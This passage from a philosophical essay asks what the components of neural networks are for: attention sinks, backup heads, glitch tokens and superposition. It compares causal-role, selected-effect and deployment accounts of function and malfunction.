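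The gate comes after softmax, so the proportions still add up to one. Sinks largely disappeared anyway once the network had another way to silence a head, which suggests that the sum-to-one rule is not enough to produce them and that training had favoured them because they silenced heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a gate that applied the same values to every head left 30.1 per cent of attention on the first token. This fits the same explanation, because different heads need to be silenced at different times.

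A little arithmetic shows how similar sinks and gates are. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by their total, Z. Suppose we add an extra term E to the total but give it no value vector. The head's output is then

ordinary output × Z ÷ (Z + E)

If Z = 3 and E = 1, the output shrinks to 75 per cent. If no token matches well, so Z is only 0.1, it shrinks to about 9 per cent. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the extra term is exactly equivalent to a gate. A first token with a value vector of zero would have the same effect. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) notes that each head in OpenAI's gpt-oss model has a learnable term of this kind.

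Sinks are therefore probably not by-products in the strict sense, even though softmax creates the need for them. They may well have the selected-effect function of keeping a head quiet. It is less clear whether they also have the function of limiting mixing. Training might favour a quiet head because it prevents vectors from becoming too similar, or simply because that head's output would be wrong for the current token. The gate removes the need for a sink in both cases. The improved performance does not show that sinks were harmful either, since Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to the gate making each head's computation more flexible.

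### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, backup name movers took over some of the copying. On a selected-effect account, these heads are for backing up the others only if backing up was useful during training, which would require the main heads to have sometimes failed or been missing.

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. This could sometimes remove a main head's output. A head that compensates for the missing output would lower the error at those steps, so training can strengthen it for that effect.

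*The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensates, even in models trained without dropout. Singh and colleagues also trained their network without dropout, and its weaker induction heads could together make up for the loss of the strongest one. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation. It may strengthen compensation in models that use it, which researchers could check by training otherwise identical networks with and without dropout.

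In a model trained without dropout, no head is ever missing during training, so training cannot have favoured compensating for a missing head. The apparent repair may instead come from heads that normally work against each other. Suppose the name movers raise the logit of "Mary" by 3, and a copy-suppression head lowers the logit by 1 in response, for a net effect of 2. If we ablate the name movers, the copy-suppression head has nothing to suppress, and the net effect is 0. The logit has fallen by only 2 although we removed a contribution of 3, so another part seems to have repaired a third of the damage.

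*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like self-repair is an opposition of this kind, already present in the intact model. It also cites Rushing and Nanda, who traced part of the effect to the network's rescaling step. When a large contribution disappears from the stream, rescaling can enlarge what remains, so that part of the compensation can be explained without selection.

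Heads that adjust to one another might still have selected-effect functions. The name movers' output varies in strength from sentence to sentence, and training could have favoured a head that responds to this variation, perhaps because doing so prevents overconfident predictions. The head's response to an ablation would then be a by-product of an adjustment that was useful on ordinary text.

### Missing histories

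Researchers can test selected-effect explanations only if they can study the network's training history. Saphra pointed to families of models with public checkpoints, including MultiBERTs and Pythia, but most released models come with only their final weights. Outsiders can train a similar network and intervene on it, but what they learn about its history is good evidence about the original only if the same structures tend to form in both for the same reasons.

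Even a public training history has gaps. Yin and Steinhardt used eight checkpoints per model, so they could have missed a structure that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints. Interventions also alter the history they are meant to explain. A penalty on syntactic attention or selectivity changes the objective that gradient descent minimises, so the network may develop in a way it never would in ordinary training.

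Timing alone is weaker evidence still, because two changes can coincide without one causing the other. In the Pythia models, the ability to learn from worked examples began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared. Yet removing most of these heads from the larger models after training hardly affected the ability. Induction heads may have been important early on and later been replaced by other heads, or something else may have caused the improvement all along. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether the ability still develops.

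## Functions that come from designers and users

Developers seldom publish a model's training history, but they usually say what the model is for. A neural network is an artefact, and people normally decide what an artefact is for by asking what its makers or users want from it. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because people make it and use it to do that. Human intentions might therefore give a network's components functions that depend on neither an investigator's interests nor selection during training.

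### How artefacts get their functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard definition of artefacts as objects that people make intentionally to accomplish some purpose. A trained network fits this definition because its developers set out to make a language model and have a purpose for it.

Philosophers disagree about where an artefact's function comes from, and some say it comes from the maker. *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (Koslicki, 2023) describes accounts on which an artefact is what its original author intended it to be, where "author" includes designers, inventors and builders. Some of these accounts also require the author to have certain beliefs. For example, gearbox designers include gears because they believe the gears can change the speed of a shaft.

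Another answer is that an artefact gets its function from how people use it. Hughes (2009), in *An artifact is to use*, introduced the idea of an instrumental function, which covers what people need to know about an artefact when they plan to do something with it. A third answer is that an artefact gets its function from a history of reproduction. Manufacturers keep copying a corkscrew design because earlier corkscrews opened bottles, and they can do this even if nobody understands why the design works so well. The most common answer is still the maker's intentions, although Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls that view "fatally flawed".

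These answers differ when people find a new use for something. Chemists developed aspirin as a painkiller, but many people now take it to prevent blood clots. The legal philosopher Kenneth Ehrenberg distinguishes an artefact's design function from its use function. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses laws as artefacts, points out that a use function can eventually become the artefact's proper function. Even philosophers who otherwise equate proper function with design function accept this.

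### Parts that nobody designed

Nobody decides to include an induction head in a language model the way an engineer decides to include gears in a gearbox. *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence* (Juvshik, 2021) argues that something is an artefact of a certain kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make an artefact of that kind. If so, a language model is an artefact, but an induction head that forms in ordinary training is not an artefact of the kind "induction head". The head could still have a function, as hearts do without being artefacts, but that function cannot come from anyone's intention to make such a head.

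In a 2024 article, *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, the philosopher Hurshman reached a broader conclusion. Iwan Williams summarises it in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper on the programme of ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology. According to Williams, Hurshman argues that the components of opaque neural networks have no intention-derived functions because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. The argument in this summary has two premises:

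- A component has an intention-derived function only if engineers have suitable beliefs about what it does.
- Engineers have no such beliefs about the components of an opaque network.

The second premise is true of most components when developers release a model, but it can become false. For example, if developers began using the direction that affects refusals to control their chatbot, they would have beliefs about that direction and a purpose for it. But only a few components would gain functions this way, and perhaps only from when people started using them.

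Williams rejects the first premise. (Someone who accepts Millikan's derived proper functions could also avoid the conclusion, by tracing a component's function to that of the training procedure.)

### Deployment functions

In 2025 Williams had looked to training to find out which task a model performs. In the 2026 paper, Williams argues that people's intentions are a better basis for deciding what a model's internal states represent. He defines deployment functions in two steps:

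- An AI system has a deployment function to G if people design, deploy or use it to G.
- A component has a deployment function to F if, by F-ing, it contributes to the system's deployment function G.

When a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's deployment function, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token. If an induction head helps by copying names from a document the user supplied, copying is the head's deployment function. This is true even if nobody at the company has heard of induction heads, because the company only has to intend that the chatbot answer questions.

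Williams supports the second step with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. According to a 2017 study by Jackson and colleagues, which he cites, the concrete lasts because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming them because this helped the concrete withstand the sea, as the Romans wanted.

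Jackson and colleagues describe the minerals as products of reactions between water and rock, so the Romans started a process that produced useful parts without their knowledge. Developers do much the same when they train a neural network.

However, the example doesn't show that the minerals' function came from the Romans' intentions. If builders kept using the recipe because earlier harbours had lasted, the function might come from this history of reproduction instead. The first batch ever made is a better test. On Williams's account, its minerals already had their function, even though builders had no earlier success to copy. A newly trained network resembles this first batch because its attention heads aren't copied from an earlier network.

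### Cummins's definition with a purpose added

Cummins lets the investigator choose which capacity of the system to explain. Williams limits the choice to what people design, deploy or use the system to do, but otherwise keeps most of Cummins's account. Researchers can still use ablation and activation patching to find a component's deployment function, as long as they test the model on something people want it to do.

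Williams sets three requirements for an account of function that is meant to explain representation in AI systems:

- It should be normative, so that components can malfunction. Because people want the chatbot to answer questions, a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning, not merely playing a different causal role.
- It should allow for misrepresentation. If a component has the function of carrying information about something and fails to do so, it misrepresents that thing.
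- It should be relevant to the explanations that interpretability researchers want. Their aims include predicting failures, reducing bad behaviour and building models that serve people better.

Williams thinks that selected-effect functions meet the first two requirements but not the third, and that deployment functions meet all three.

The definition alone doesn't quite explain how a component can fail at its function. It gives a component a deployment function only if the component contributes to what the system is for, so a component that contributes nothing has no such function to fail at. The phrase "characteristic contribution" suggests looking at what the component usually contributes. A head that normally copies the right name then has that function even on a question where it fails to do so.

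A head that never works is a harder case, because it has no usual contribution. Hughes defines malfunction as an inability to perform as well as normal examples of the same type. We could compare a damaged head in one copy of a model with the same head in other copies. But copies of a released model normally have identical weights, so this comparison would not reveal a flaw they all share.

### Does a human purpose solve the liberality problem?

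Limiting functions to what people want rules out some of the cases that were problems for Cummins's account. An induction head helps a model repeat a writer's misspelling, but people don't normally use models for that, so repeating misspellings isn't a deployment function of the head. A random network that nobody uses has no deployment functions.

The limit to human purposes doesn't rule out everything we might like to exclude. Suppose developers design a model to fit into 250 megabytes of a phone's memory, and one attention head takes up 0.4 megabytes. The head's small size helps the model fit, as the developers intended. Taking up 0.4 megabytes therefore seems to be one of the head's deployment functions, which is as odd as saying that the heart has the function of weighing 300 grams. Williams could exclude this case by borrowing Craver's requirement that the result depend on how the parts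 are organised.

The limit also has little effect on a general-purpose chatbot. People use chatbots to write code, translate letters and make up bedtime stories, among many other things, so almost any useful capacity we choose to explain will be one that somebody wants.

A network's purpose doesn't help us choose between conflicting analyses of its components either. If a company deployed Méloux and colleagues' small network to compute XOR, we would know what the network was for, but not whether a given neuron was for computing AND or OR.

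A defender of deployment functions also has to accept that a component can acquire a function by luck. Suppose a head formed because it helped predict recipes, but also happens to help a chatbot recognise sarcasm. As soon as people use the chatbot for that, recognising sarcasm becomes part of what the head is for. This seems wrong for organs but less strange for artefacts, such as Cummins's fallen stone, which also became a sundial by luck.

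### When people want different things

Suppose a developer designs a chatbot to refuse to write fraudulent emails, and a swindler finds a way to make it write them. For Williams, a system's functions include anything people design, deploy or use it to do, so the chatbot's functions include both refusing to write the emails and writing them. A direction that produces refusals contributes to the developer's aim and obstructs the swindler's. If the chatbot refuses the next request, it has done what it is supposed to do by the developer's standard but failed by the swindler's.

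Williams could reply that functions are relative to people. That would remove the contradiction but weaken the norm, because "the chatbot is supposed to do this" would mean only that somebody wants it to. The account would then be closer to Cummins's, with the user's interests replacing the investigator's.

He could instead give priority to the designer, as author-intention accounts do. The swindler's aim would no longer count, but neither would good uses the developer hadn't thought of, such as a doctor using a general chatbot to simplify medical letters.

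Another option is to count only established uses, in line with Ehrenberg's point that a use can become what an artefact is for. A practice shared by thousands of doctors would then count, but a single swindler's use would not. But we can't tell whether a use is established without looking at the past, so functions would again depend on history, this time on how people used the model rather than how it was trained.

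The Pioneer Centre for AI's *P1 Programs*, which describes research Williams takes part in, lists as an open question how user and designer intentions help shape the functions of components. It also raises the question of how a whole system's tasks relate to its training objective.

### Models that nobody deploys

A base model is a language model that has gone through pre-training but not fine-tuning. It can have deployment functions even if nobody deploys it, because design is enough on Williams's definition. The functions of its components depend on what the developers intended. If they wanted a model that predicts text, a head's function is whatever it contributes to prediction. If they only wanted a starting point for a chatbot, its function is whatever it contributes to successful fine-tuning. Two base models with identical weights could therefore have components with different functions.

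Checkpoints are harder to classify. A training program may save hundreds of them automatically, and nobody may ever open most of them. An induction head in such a checkpoint copies text, and training may already have favoured it for doing so. Whether it has a deployment function depends on whether the developers' plans for the finished model also cover its unfinished versions. If someone later used the checkpoint, its components could gain deployment functions without any change to their weights.

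People can also use a model for a purpose that has little to do with what it was built for. If a lecturer uses GPT-2 small to show students a head that works against the correct answer, L10H7 contributes to the demonstration by lowering the logit of "Mary". On Williams's definition, that is now one of the head's functions.

### Predicting text and answering questions

The selected-effect and deployment accounts differ most over a model that people use for something other than what it learned to do. Suppose developers train a chatbot only to predict text, then deploy it only to answer factual questions. The accounts would assign functions to three imaginary components as follows:

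| Component | Selected-effect function | Deployment function |
|---|---|---|
| A head that copies names from earlier text | Copying, if training favoured the head for that | Copying, if it helps the chatbot answer questions |
| A head that helps predict code in a rare programming language | Helping to predict that code, if training favoured the head for that | None, if the head doesn't help with factual questions |
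| A last layer that developers froze at its random starting weights | None, because training never changed or selected it | Turning activations into answers |

On both accounts, the copying head's function is to copy, but for different reasons. Copying is its function on the selected-effect account because it helped the model predict text during training, and on the deployment account because it helps users get answers now.

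The deployment account is less clear about an internal state that promotes popular errors. Suppose a user asks how long a goldfish's memory lasts, and the state raises the probability of "three seconds", a common myth. If pre-training favoured the state for promoting likely text, the state has performed its selected-effect function. The chatbot as a whole has failed at its deployment function, because people deployed it to give correct answers.

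Whether the state has also failed depends on how we describe its contribution. The state may usually help by tracking common wording, since what people commonly write is often true. If that is its function, it performed it on the goldfish question too, although the answer was wrong. If its function is to track the facts, it failed and misrepresented them. We can't decide between these descriptions just by knowing that the chatbot is for answering questions correctly.

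The frog's detector raised the same problem for selected-effect theorists, and similar replies are available here. Following Neander, we could ask what the state responds to, which researchers could test with questions on which popular belief and fact differ. If the state follows popular belief, then tracking popular belief is its function, and it hasn't misrepresented anything. Following Millikan, we could ask what has to be true for the state to help the chatbot answer correctly. The state would then misrepresent a fact about goldfish. Williams needs something like Millikan's reply if he wants to say that the state misrepresents how long goldfish remember.

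The two accounts agree more closely if developers fine-tune the chatbot using judges who check the facts. Training then favours states that help produce correct answers, which people also want from the chatbot.

Where the accounts still differ, Williams argues that interpretability researchers should prefer deployment functions, because their concerns are "largely ahistorical". They want to explain how components contribute to the tasks people use a model for, even if training stabilised different roles. This is a good reason to judge a chatbot's answers by what its users need. But predicting failures is one of the aims Williams lists, and training history can help with that. If we know that pre-training rewarded likely text, true or not, then even before anyone has found the components responsible, we can expect the chatbot to make mistakes about goldfish and other subjects about which people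 often repeat myths.

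## Malfunction and the norms it presupposes

A chatbot that repeats the myth about goldfish has failed its user, but that doesn't mean any of its components has malfunctioned. A component malfunctions only if it falls short of a standard (what philosophers call a norm) that still applies to it.

Cummins's definition doesn't seem to provide one. Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, sets out the usual argument:

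- A part has the function of φ-ing only if it can φ in the system.
- A malfunctioning part has the function of φ-ing but cannot φ.
- So a malfunctioning part would have to be both able and unable to φ, which is impossible.

Most failing hearts still pump a little, but on the causal-role account they lack the function if we describe it as pumping with a certain efficiency, because they cannot do that. Cummins accepted this conclusion. Boorse similarly held that a can opener that no longer opens cans may have the intended function of opening them but doesn't have the function.

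### Standards for a causal-role account

A causal-role theorist could add a statistical norm, so that a part malfunctions if it contributes much less than parts of its kind usually do. We would then have to decide what to compare the part with. We might compare an attention head with the same head on other inputs, or with similar heads in other networks.

The choice of comparison group can reverse the verdict. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) made twelve pruned versions of GPT-2 small, each with some of its heads or neurons removed. They tested these on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. The original model usually preferred the right name, but in eleven of the twelve pruned versions the average logit difference favoured the wrong one. Among the pruned versions, a preference for the right name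 is therefore abnormal. Nobody would use them as the standard, but that is because we already regard pruning as harmful, which we can't learn from the statistics alone. Similarly, if an infection weakened almost everyone's heart, those hearts would still be failing even though weak hearts had become typical.

Another option is to take the norm from the investigator's purpose. If we want to explain how a model chooses "Mary", a head fails when it doesn't do what our explanation requires. Whether a head is malfunctioning then depends on what we are trying to explain. Head L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary", so it seems to malfunction when we study the choice of names, but it often improves predictions of ordinary text.

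Conley rejects the original argument because "can" does not specify the circumstances. A failing heart cannot pump efficiently unaided, but it may be able to with medication. Cummins's definition requires only that the heart can pump efficiently in some circumstances, which is compatible with the diagnosis that it cannot do so in normal ones.

Conley illustrates the point with two identical rockets, only one of which has fuel. An engineer planning tomorrow's launch says that the empty rocket can launch, because the crew only has to fill the tank and press the button. When a villain runs for the button, a supervisor is relieved that the same rocket cannot launch. Both are right, because the engineer counts fuel among the things the crew will supply and the supervisor doesn't. On Conley's model, a malfunctioning part can still φ, but we have to supply more than usual:

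conditions a malfunctioning part needs = normal conditions + at least one more

Conley's account suits heads that researchers have disabled, because a head whose output they set to zero can copy text again as soon as they stop. But a head with random weights could also copy text after enough training, and it would be odd to call every untrained head a broken induction head. To avoid this, we have to limit the conditions that count and decide which circumstances are normal. Conley deliberately leaves the second choice open, mentioning statistics, evolutionary history and designers' intentions as possible guides. His account therefore removes the contradiction but doesn't supply the norm.

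### Davies's argument against selected-effect malfunction

Selected-effect theorists have long claimed that a heart's selection history determines what it is supposed to do, even if disease now prevents it from doing so. Davies (2000) argues in *Malfunctions* that their account, too, makes malfunction impossible.

Davies's argument depends on what selection requires. Metapsychology's *Norms of Nature*, a review of his later book on the subject, lists three categories: a general type with variation in it, a narrower type that selection favoured, and a narrower type that it didn't. For hearts, these would be all hearts, those that pumped well, and those that pumped badly. On his reasoning, the function belongs to the type that selection favoured, the hearts that pumped well. A heart that cannot pump, whether because of a birth defect or disease, isn't a member of that type, so it has no function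 that it could fail to perform.

Defenders of selected-effect functions can reply that descent determines a part's type. On this view, a diseased heart is a heart because the body built it from an inherited plan, which persists because earlier hearts built from it pumped well. It is still a heart even if the body carried out the plan badly.

Descent alone doesn't make a part a heart, because a person's lungs also come from ancestors who had hearts. A defender of the selected-effect account can add that the part must have developed in roughly the same way as successful hearts did. This requirement includes a heart with a hole between its chambers but excludes a shapeless lump of muscle. Some cases will be borderline, as with most biological categories.

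Davies's argument is weaker against parts that used to work. Even if something must be able to pump to become a heart, he needs a further reason to say that it stops being a heart when it loses that ability. A defender of the selected-effect account can deny that it does, and then needs the appeal to descent only for parts that were defective from the start.

### One head instead of a line of hearts

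An attention head has no ancestors during training, so a selected-effect account has to rely on the head's continuity instead of descent. Head L9H9, for example, occupies the same place in the architecture at every training step. If retention can count as selection, the head's own past can give it a function.

Malfunction in networks differs from malfunction in organisms. A baby's heart can be defective from the start and still be for pumping, because other hearts pumped before it. An attention head that has never copied text cannot have been retained for copying it, so it has no copying function to fail at unless it derives one from the training procedure.

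Continuity also doesn't distinguish a broken head from one whose function has changed. Some heads in the Pythia models behaved like induction heads early in training and like function-vector heads later. Such a head isn't broken if training favoured the new role, even if it no longer copies. But a head that stopped copying because someone rounded its weights too coarsely is broken. The difference is that the first head got its new role from the same process that gave it its original function, while rounding interfered with the second.

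Some changes are harder to classify. A training step that is too large might wreck a head and raise the loss. The step is part of training, but usefulness doesn't explain the change, so it seems best to count it as damage. If other heads then take over the job permanently, the wrecked head eventually has no function on a modern-history account.

Something closer to descent occurs after training, when developers copy the finished weights onto many machines and people compress some of those copies into smaller models. A head in a compressed model therefore has a predecessor, and a copying error could make it defective from the start.

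A component can be involved in a failure in at least four ways. It may be damaged, or it may be intact but in abnormal conditions. It may have no selected function. Or it may do what training favoured it for, even though people want something else.

### A head with damaged weights

Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run. One method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely. A 4-bit weight, for example, can take only 16 values.

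Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured what this does to the heads that retrieve the right name in the Mary-and-John task. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they quantized the ten heads that contributed most. They then separated the damage from its effect on the answer:

loss in the answer = loss in the damaged heads − compensation by the rest of the network

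The heads' direct contribution to the logit difference fell by 1.70, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54. The rest of the network, including its final rescaling step, made up for the other 1.16. Gupta and colleagues deliberately used a poor rounding method, so these figures don't measure the harm careful compression would do.

They also removed heads completely and compared models at the same amount of damage, a loss of 0.5 in direct contribution. They estimated that the 410-million-parameter model more than made up for the loss, ending with a logit difference about 0.05 above the original value, while the 12-billion-parameter model's logit difference remained about 0.38 below its original value.

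Someone who looked only at the answers would therefore find nothing wrong with the smaller model, even though some of its heads were gone. To show that a component is damaged, researchers have to measure the component itself and compare it with a standard, which here is what the same heads contributed before the intervention. That comparison shows a loss of ability. On the selected-effect account, the loss is also a malfunction only if training favoured the heads for retrieving names. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

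### Intact parts in abnormal conditions

Faumi and Sumanathilaka produced both damaged heads and intact heads that did the wrong thing. In one version of GPT-2 small, they removed the half of the attention heads with the smallest query weights. These included the name movers, whose contribution fell to zero. The model preferred the right name in 45.7 per cent of the test sentences, which is close to chance.

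In another version, they removed 30 per cent of the MLP neurons and left every head alone. This model did much worse and scored the right name higher in 17.7 per cent of the sentences. The name movers, which had originally added 3.576 to the logit difference, now subtracted 1.102. In sentences like the example, head L9H6 gave 65 per cent of its attention to "John" and 5 per cent to "Mary". It apparently still copied whatever it attended to, but the altered residual stream directed it to the wrong name.

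These name movers resemble a healthy heart in someone who has lost too much blood. The heart fails to deliver enough oxygen, but a new heart wouldn't help. On Millikan's account, the name movers keep their function but fail to perform it because their Normal conditions no longer hold. Many people would not call this a malfunction, because they reserve that word for a fault in the part itself.

The same intervention can damage one component and put another in abnormal conditions. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. GPT-2 relies mainly on its MLP blocks for this. Removing the same 30 per cent of neurons reduced accuracy from 94.0 to 0.2 per cent, probably because this time it destroyed much of the computation itself.

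The evidence comes from one small model and one random seed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 30 per cent were the neurons with the smallest or the largest weights. This makes the explanation of what those neurons had supplied to the name movers uncertain, but the finding that intact heads attended to the wrong name doesn't depend on that explanation.

Parts of a network can also operate under abnormal conditions when nothing has been removed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, the company's researchers found features that lead the model by default to say it can't answer a question. Features for familiar names suppress this default, so the model answers. By changing the activations of such features, the researchers could make the model respond as if it had information it lacked, or as if it lacked information it had.

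This circuit seems to have misfired when the model had to name a paper by a particular author. The author's name was familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model didn't have a title and made one up. The researchers had some evidence for this explanation but did not consider it settled.

Suppose training favoured the suppression because a model usually has facts about names it has often encountered. A half-known name breaks that connection, so the features fail because of the conditions, not a fault in the features. But nobody has traced how these features developed. If half-known names were common in training and guessing about them often improved performance, the invented title may be the kind of output that training favoured.

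*Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function* gives another reason not to call the invented title a malfunction, because it argues that mistakes are a phenomenon in their own right and not just a kind of malfunction. A frog with healthy eyes that snaps at a speck of dirt has plausibly made a mistake, although none of its parts is defective. Claude 3.5 Haiku could likewise have made a mistake when it invented the title, without any of its components being defective.

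### Tokens that the model never learned

Developers normally choose a model's vocabulary before they train it, so the vocabulary can include tokens that hardly ever occur in the training text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) call these "glitch tokens" and report finding them in a wide range of models. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Including such a token in a prompt can make a model behave strangely.

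If a token never occurs in the training text, the slope is zero for every number in its initial vector, so training leaves the vector at its random starting values, apart from any shrinking through weight decay. The vector helps cause the strange behaviour, but training never selected it for any effect. On a selected-effect account, it cannot malfunction because it isn't supposed to do anything.

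The weights that produce the token's logit have a different history. For each prediction,

slope for a token's logit = probability the model gave it − (1 if it came next, otherwise 0)

If the model gives the glitch token a probability of 0.001, the slope is 0.001, and training lowers the logit a little. Because the token never comes next, this happens at every prediction. The output weights may therefore have the selected-effect function of keeping the model from producing the token, even though the input vector has no function. (Some models use the same numbers for input and output, and then the two cannot be separated in this way.)

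### Image features that people don't want

Image classifiers can mislabel a picture when someone alters it too slightly for people to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that this often happens because the network relies on faint patterns in photographs, rather than because the network is defective. These patterns help to predict the right label, so training favours using them. They called these patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change to the picture can reverse what they indicate.

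"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports a test of whether faint patterns in pictures carry real information about the labels. The researchers altered pictures slightly so that a trained network gave them the wrong label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. Although the labels looked like plain errors to a person, the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. This is good evidence that the faint patterns do carry such information.

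On an altered picture, a component that responds to one of these patterns succeeds by Neander's standard but fails by Millikan's, like the weight on the second cue in the network with two inputs.

This disagreement disappears on ordinary photographs, where the component does what training favoured it for, under the conditions it was trained in. Its users may still object, because they want a classifier that relies on ears and whiskers. To satisfy them, the developers would have to change what training rewards rather than repair the component.

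### How the verdicts differ

The table applies Cummins's definition without any added norm. Its selected-effect verdicts assume that training favoured the components for the effects described above.

| Case | Causal-role account | Selected-effect account | Deployment account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse rounding weakens a head that copies names | The head contributes less | Malfunction | Malfunction, if users need the copying |
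| A half-known name suppresses the model's default refusal | The features help explain the invented answer | Failure in abnormal conditions | Failure, because users want true answers |
| An untrained token vector produces strange text | The vector helps explain the text | No function, so no failure | The model fails, but the vector never made a useful contribution to fall short of |
| A component uses a faint pattern in an ordinary photograph | The component helps explain the label | Success | Failure, if people want the classifier to ignore such patterns |

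The causal-role column contains no failures. A causal-role theorist who adopted a statistical norm could count the weakened head as failing, but would probably still count using the faint pattern as a success, because such components usually use it.

### When the function is to carry information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The person's mental state is directed at the paper, but its content is "cat". Misrepresentation is this kind of mismatch between what a state is directed at and what it represents.

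*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability and philosophy, applies the idea to neural networks. Suppose a direction in a network is active for horses and for some cows seen at night. If we go only by what activates it, the direction represents "horse or cow at night" and is never wrong. We need a reason to exclude the cows from the direction's meaning before we can say that the network has mistaken a cow for a horse.

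A selected-effect function could provide a reason to count some activations as misrepresentations. If training favoured a direction because it signalled horses, the direction fails at its function when a cow activates it. Misrepresentation is then one way of failing at a function, and poor light can be enough to cause it even when the direction is undamaged.

If this is right, some components that seem to respond to several unrelated things may have a single function and sometimes malfunction. To tell whether a component is like this, researchers would have to find out what training favoured it for, because more examples of what activates it would not be enough alone.

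A reader of the dialogue objected that purposes are unnecessary, because we can look at the network's predictions. If the direction leads the network to predict that a torch will reveal a horse, and the torch reveals a cow, the network was wrong. If it leads the network to give horse and cow equal chances, then "horse or cow at night" was the correct interpretation of the direction.

This suggests a useful experiment, because researchers can activate a direction and see what the network predicts without knowing its training history. But the reader's proposal moves the norm from the component to the output rather than removing it, because to call the output wrong, we have to assume that it is supposed to match what is there. That assumption comes from the training objective or from what people use the network to do.

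### What "supposed to" means

Davies doubts that history can create a norm at all. According to Metapsychology, he challenges selected-effect theorists to explain what kind of normativity a history of reproductive success is meant to produce. In his 2001 book, according to Conley, Davies argues that when we say a part has malfunctioned, we are only projecting our own desires and expectations onto it.

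Many selected-effect theorists mean less by "norm" than this challenge suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they regard functional norms as descriptive, and may all agree that nothing about what ought to happen follows from a function alone. Similarly, we can say that a July day was colder than normal without thinking that it ought to have been warmer. "This heart is supposed to pump" then means roughly that the heart belongs to a type that selection favoured for pumping. A viral protein can be supposed, in this sense, to help the virus enter human cells, yet nobody has a reason to help a defective copy work.

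Davies could reply that talk of malfunction then just compares a part with its past. That is true, but the comparison is useful. Restoring the name movers' input should make them work again if only the input has changed, but it won't if coarse rounding has damaged them.

Whether anyone should repair a component depends on whether its function is worth serving. This is true even of deployment functions, which come from what people want. The fact that someone wants a chatbot to write fraudulent emails gives the developer no reason to repair a component that has stopped helping with them. A developer may even have good reason to remove a component that works exactly as training favoured, such as one that relies on faint patterns in photographs.

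## Neurons, directions, features and circuits as bearers of functions

To repair or remove a component, a developer has to know where it begins and ends. The boundaries of a kidney are usually clear, but researchers can divide the same neural network into neurons, attention heads, directions, features or circuits, and each division produces different parts that might have a function.

The causal-role and selected-effect accounts have different criteria for whether a part of a network can have a function. The causal-role account requires that we be able to isolate what the part contributes, which in practice we do by ablating or patching it.

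On the selected-effect account, training must also be able to keep or strengthen the part because of its effects. The part therefore has to last from one training step to the next, and what it does has to influence how training changes it.

### Neurons and attention heads

Researchers can easily test neurons by ablating them one by one, because the architecture already separates them. But many neurons are polysemantic. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of the parts researchers choose to study, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

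A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of a neuron of its own. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, have to carry three features:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only A is present, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the next layer detects both features, but at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features occur together.

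The first neuron responds to all three features. Ablating it lowers the reading for A from 1 to 0, but lowers the readings for B and C only to about 0.75. The neuron helps to carry all three features, although this result might lead us to call it the neuron for A. Cummins's definition allows a neuron to have several functions, but ablating the neuron disturbs all of them at once.

Neurons also meet the selected-effect criterion, since training keeps or changes their weights according to their effects. But training may have favoured a neuron's connections for different reasons, so the neuron may not have been selected for any single effect.

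Attention heads have the same problem, and a single function may also be spread over several of them. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, studied how GPT-2 small keeps track of which name comes first in the sentence about Mary and John. They looked for this information in the heads of layer 8, including two that Wang and colleagues had classed as S-inhibition heads. Replacing the information in any one head never switched the model's answer, and replacing it in those two heads together did so less than 20 per cent of the time. This measure counts only complete switches, so a head that supplies part of the signal can score zero. Even so, the result suggests that a group of heads has the function of signalling the position.

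### Directions that the network does not use

A direction can involve many neurons, so it is a better candidate than a single neuron for carrying a single feature. But every layer contains infinitely many directions, and researchers have to choose or learn the numbers that define one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction found this way can seem to have a role that it acquires only during the experiment.

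Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, which turns an input *x* into

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

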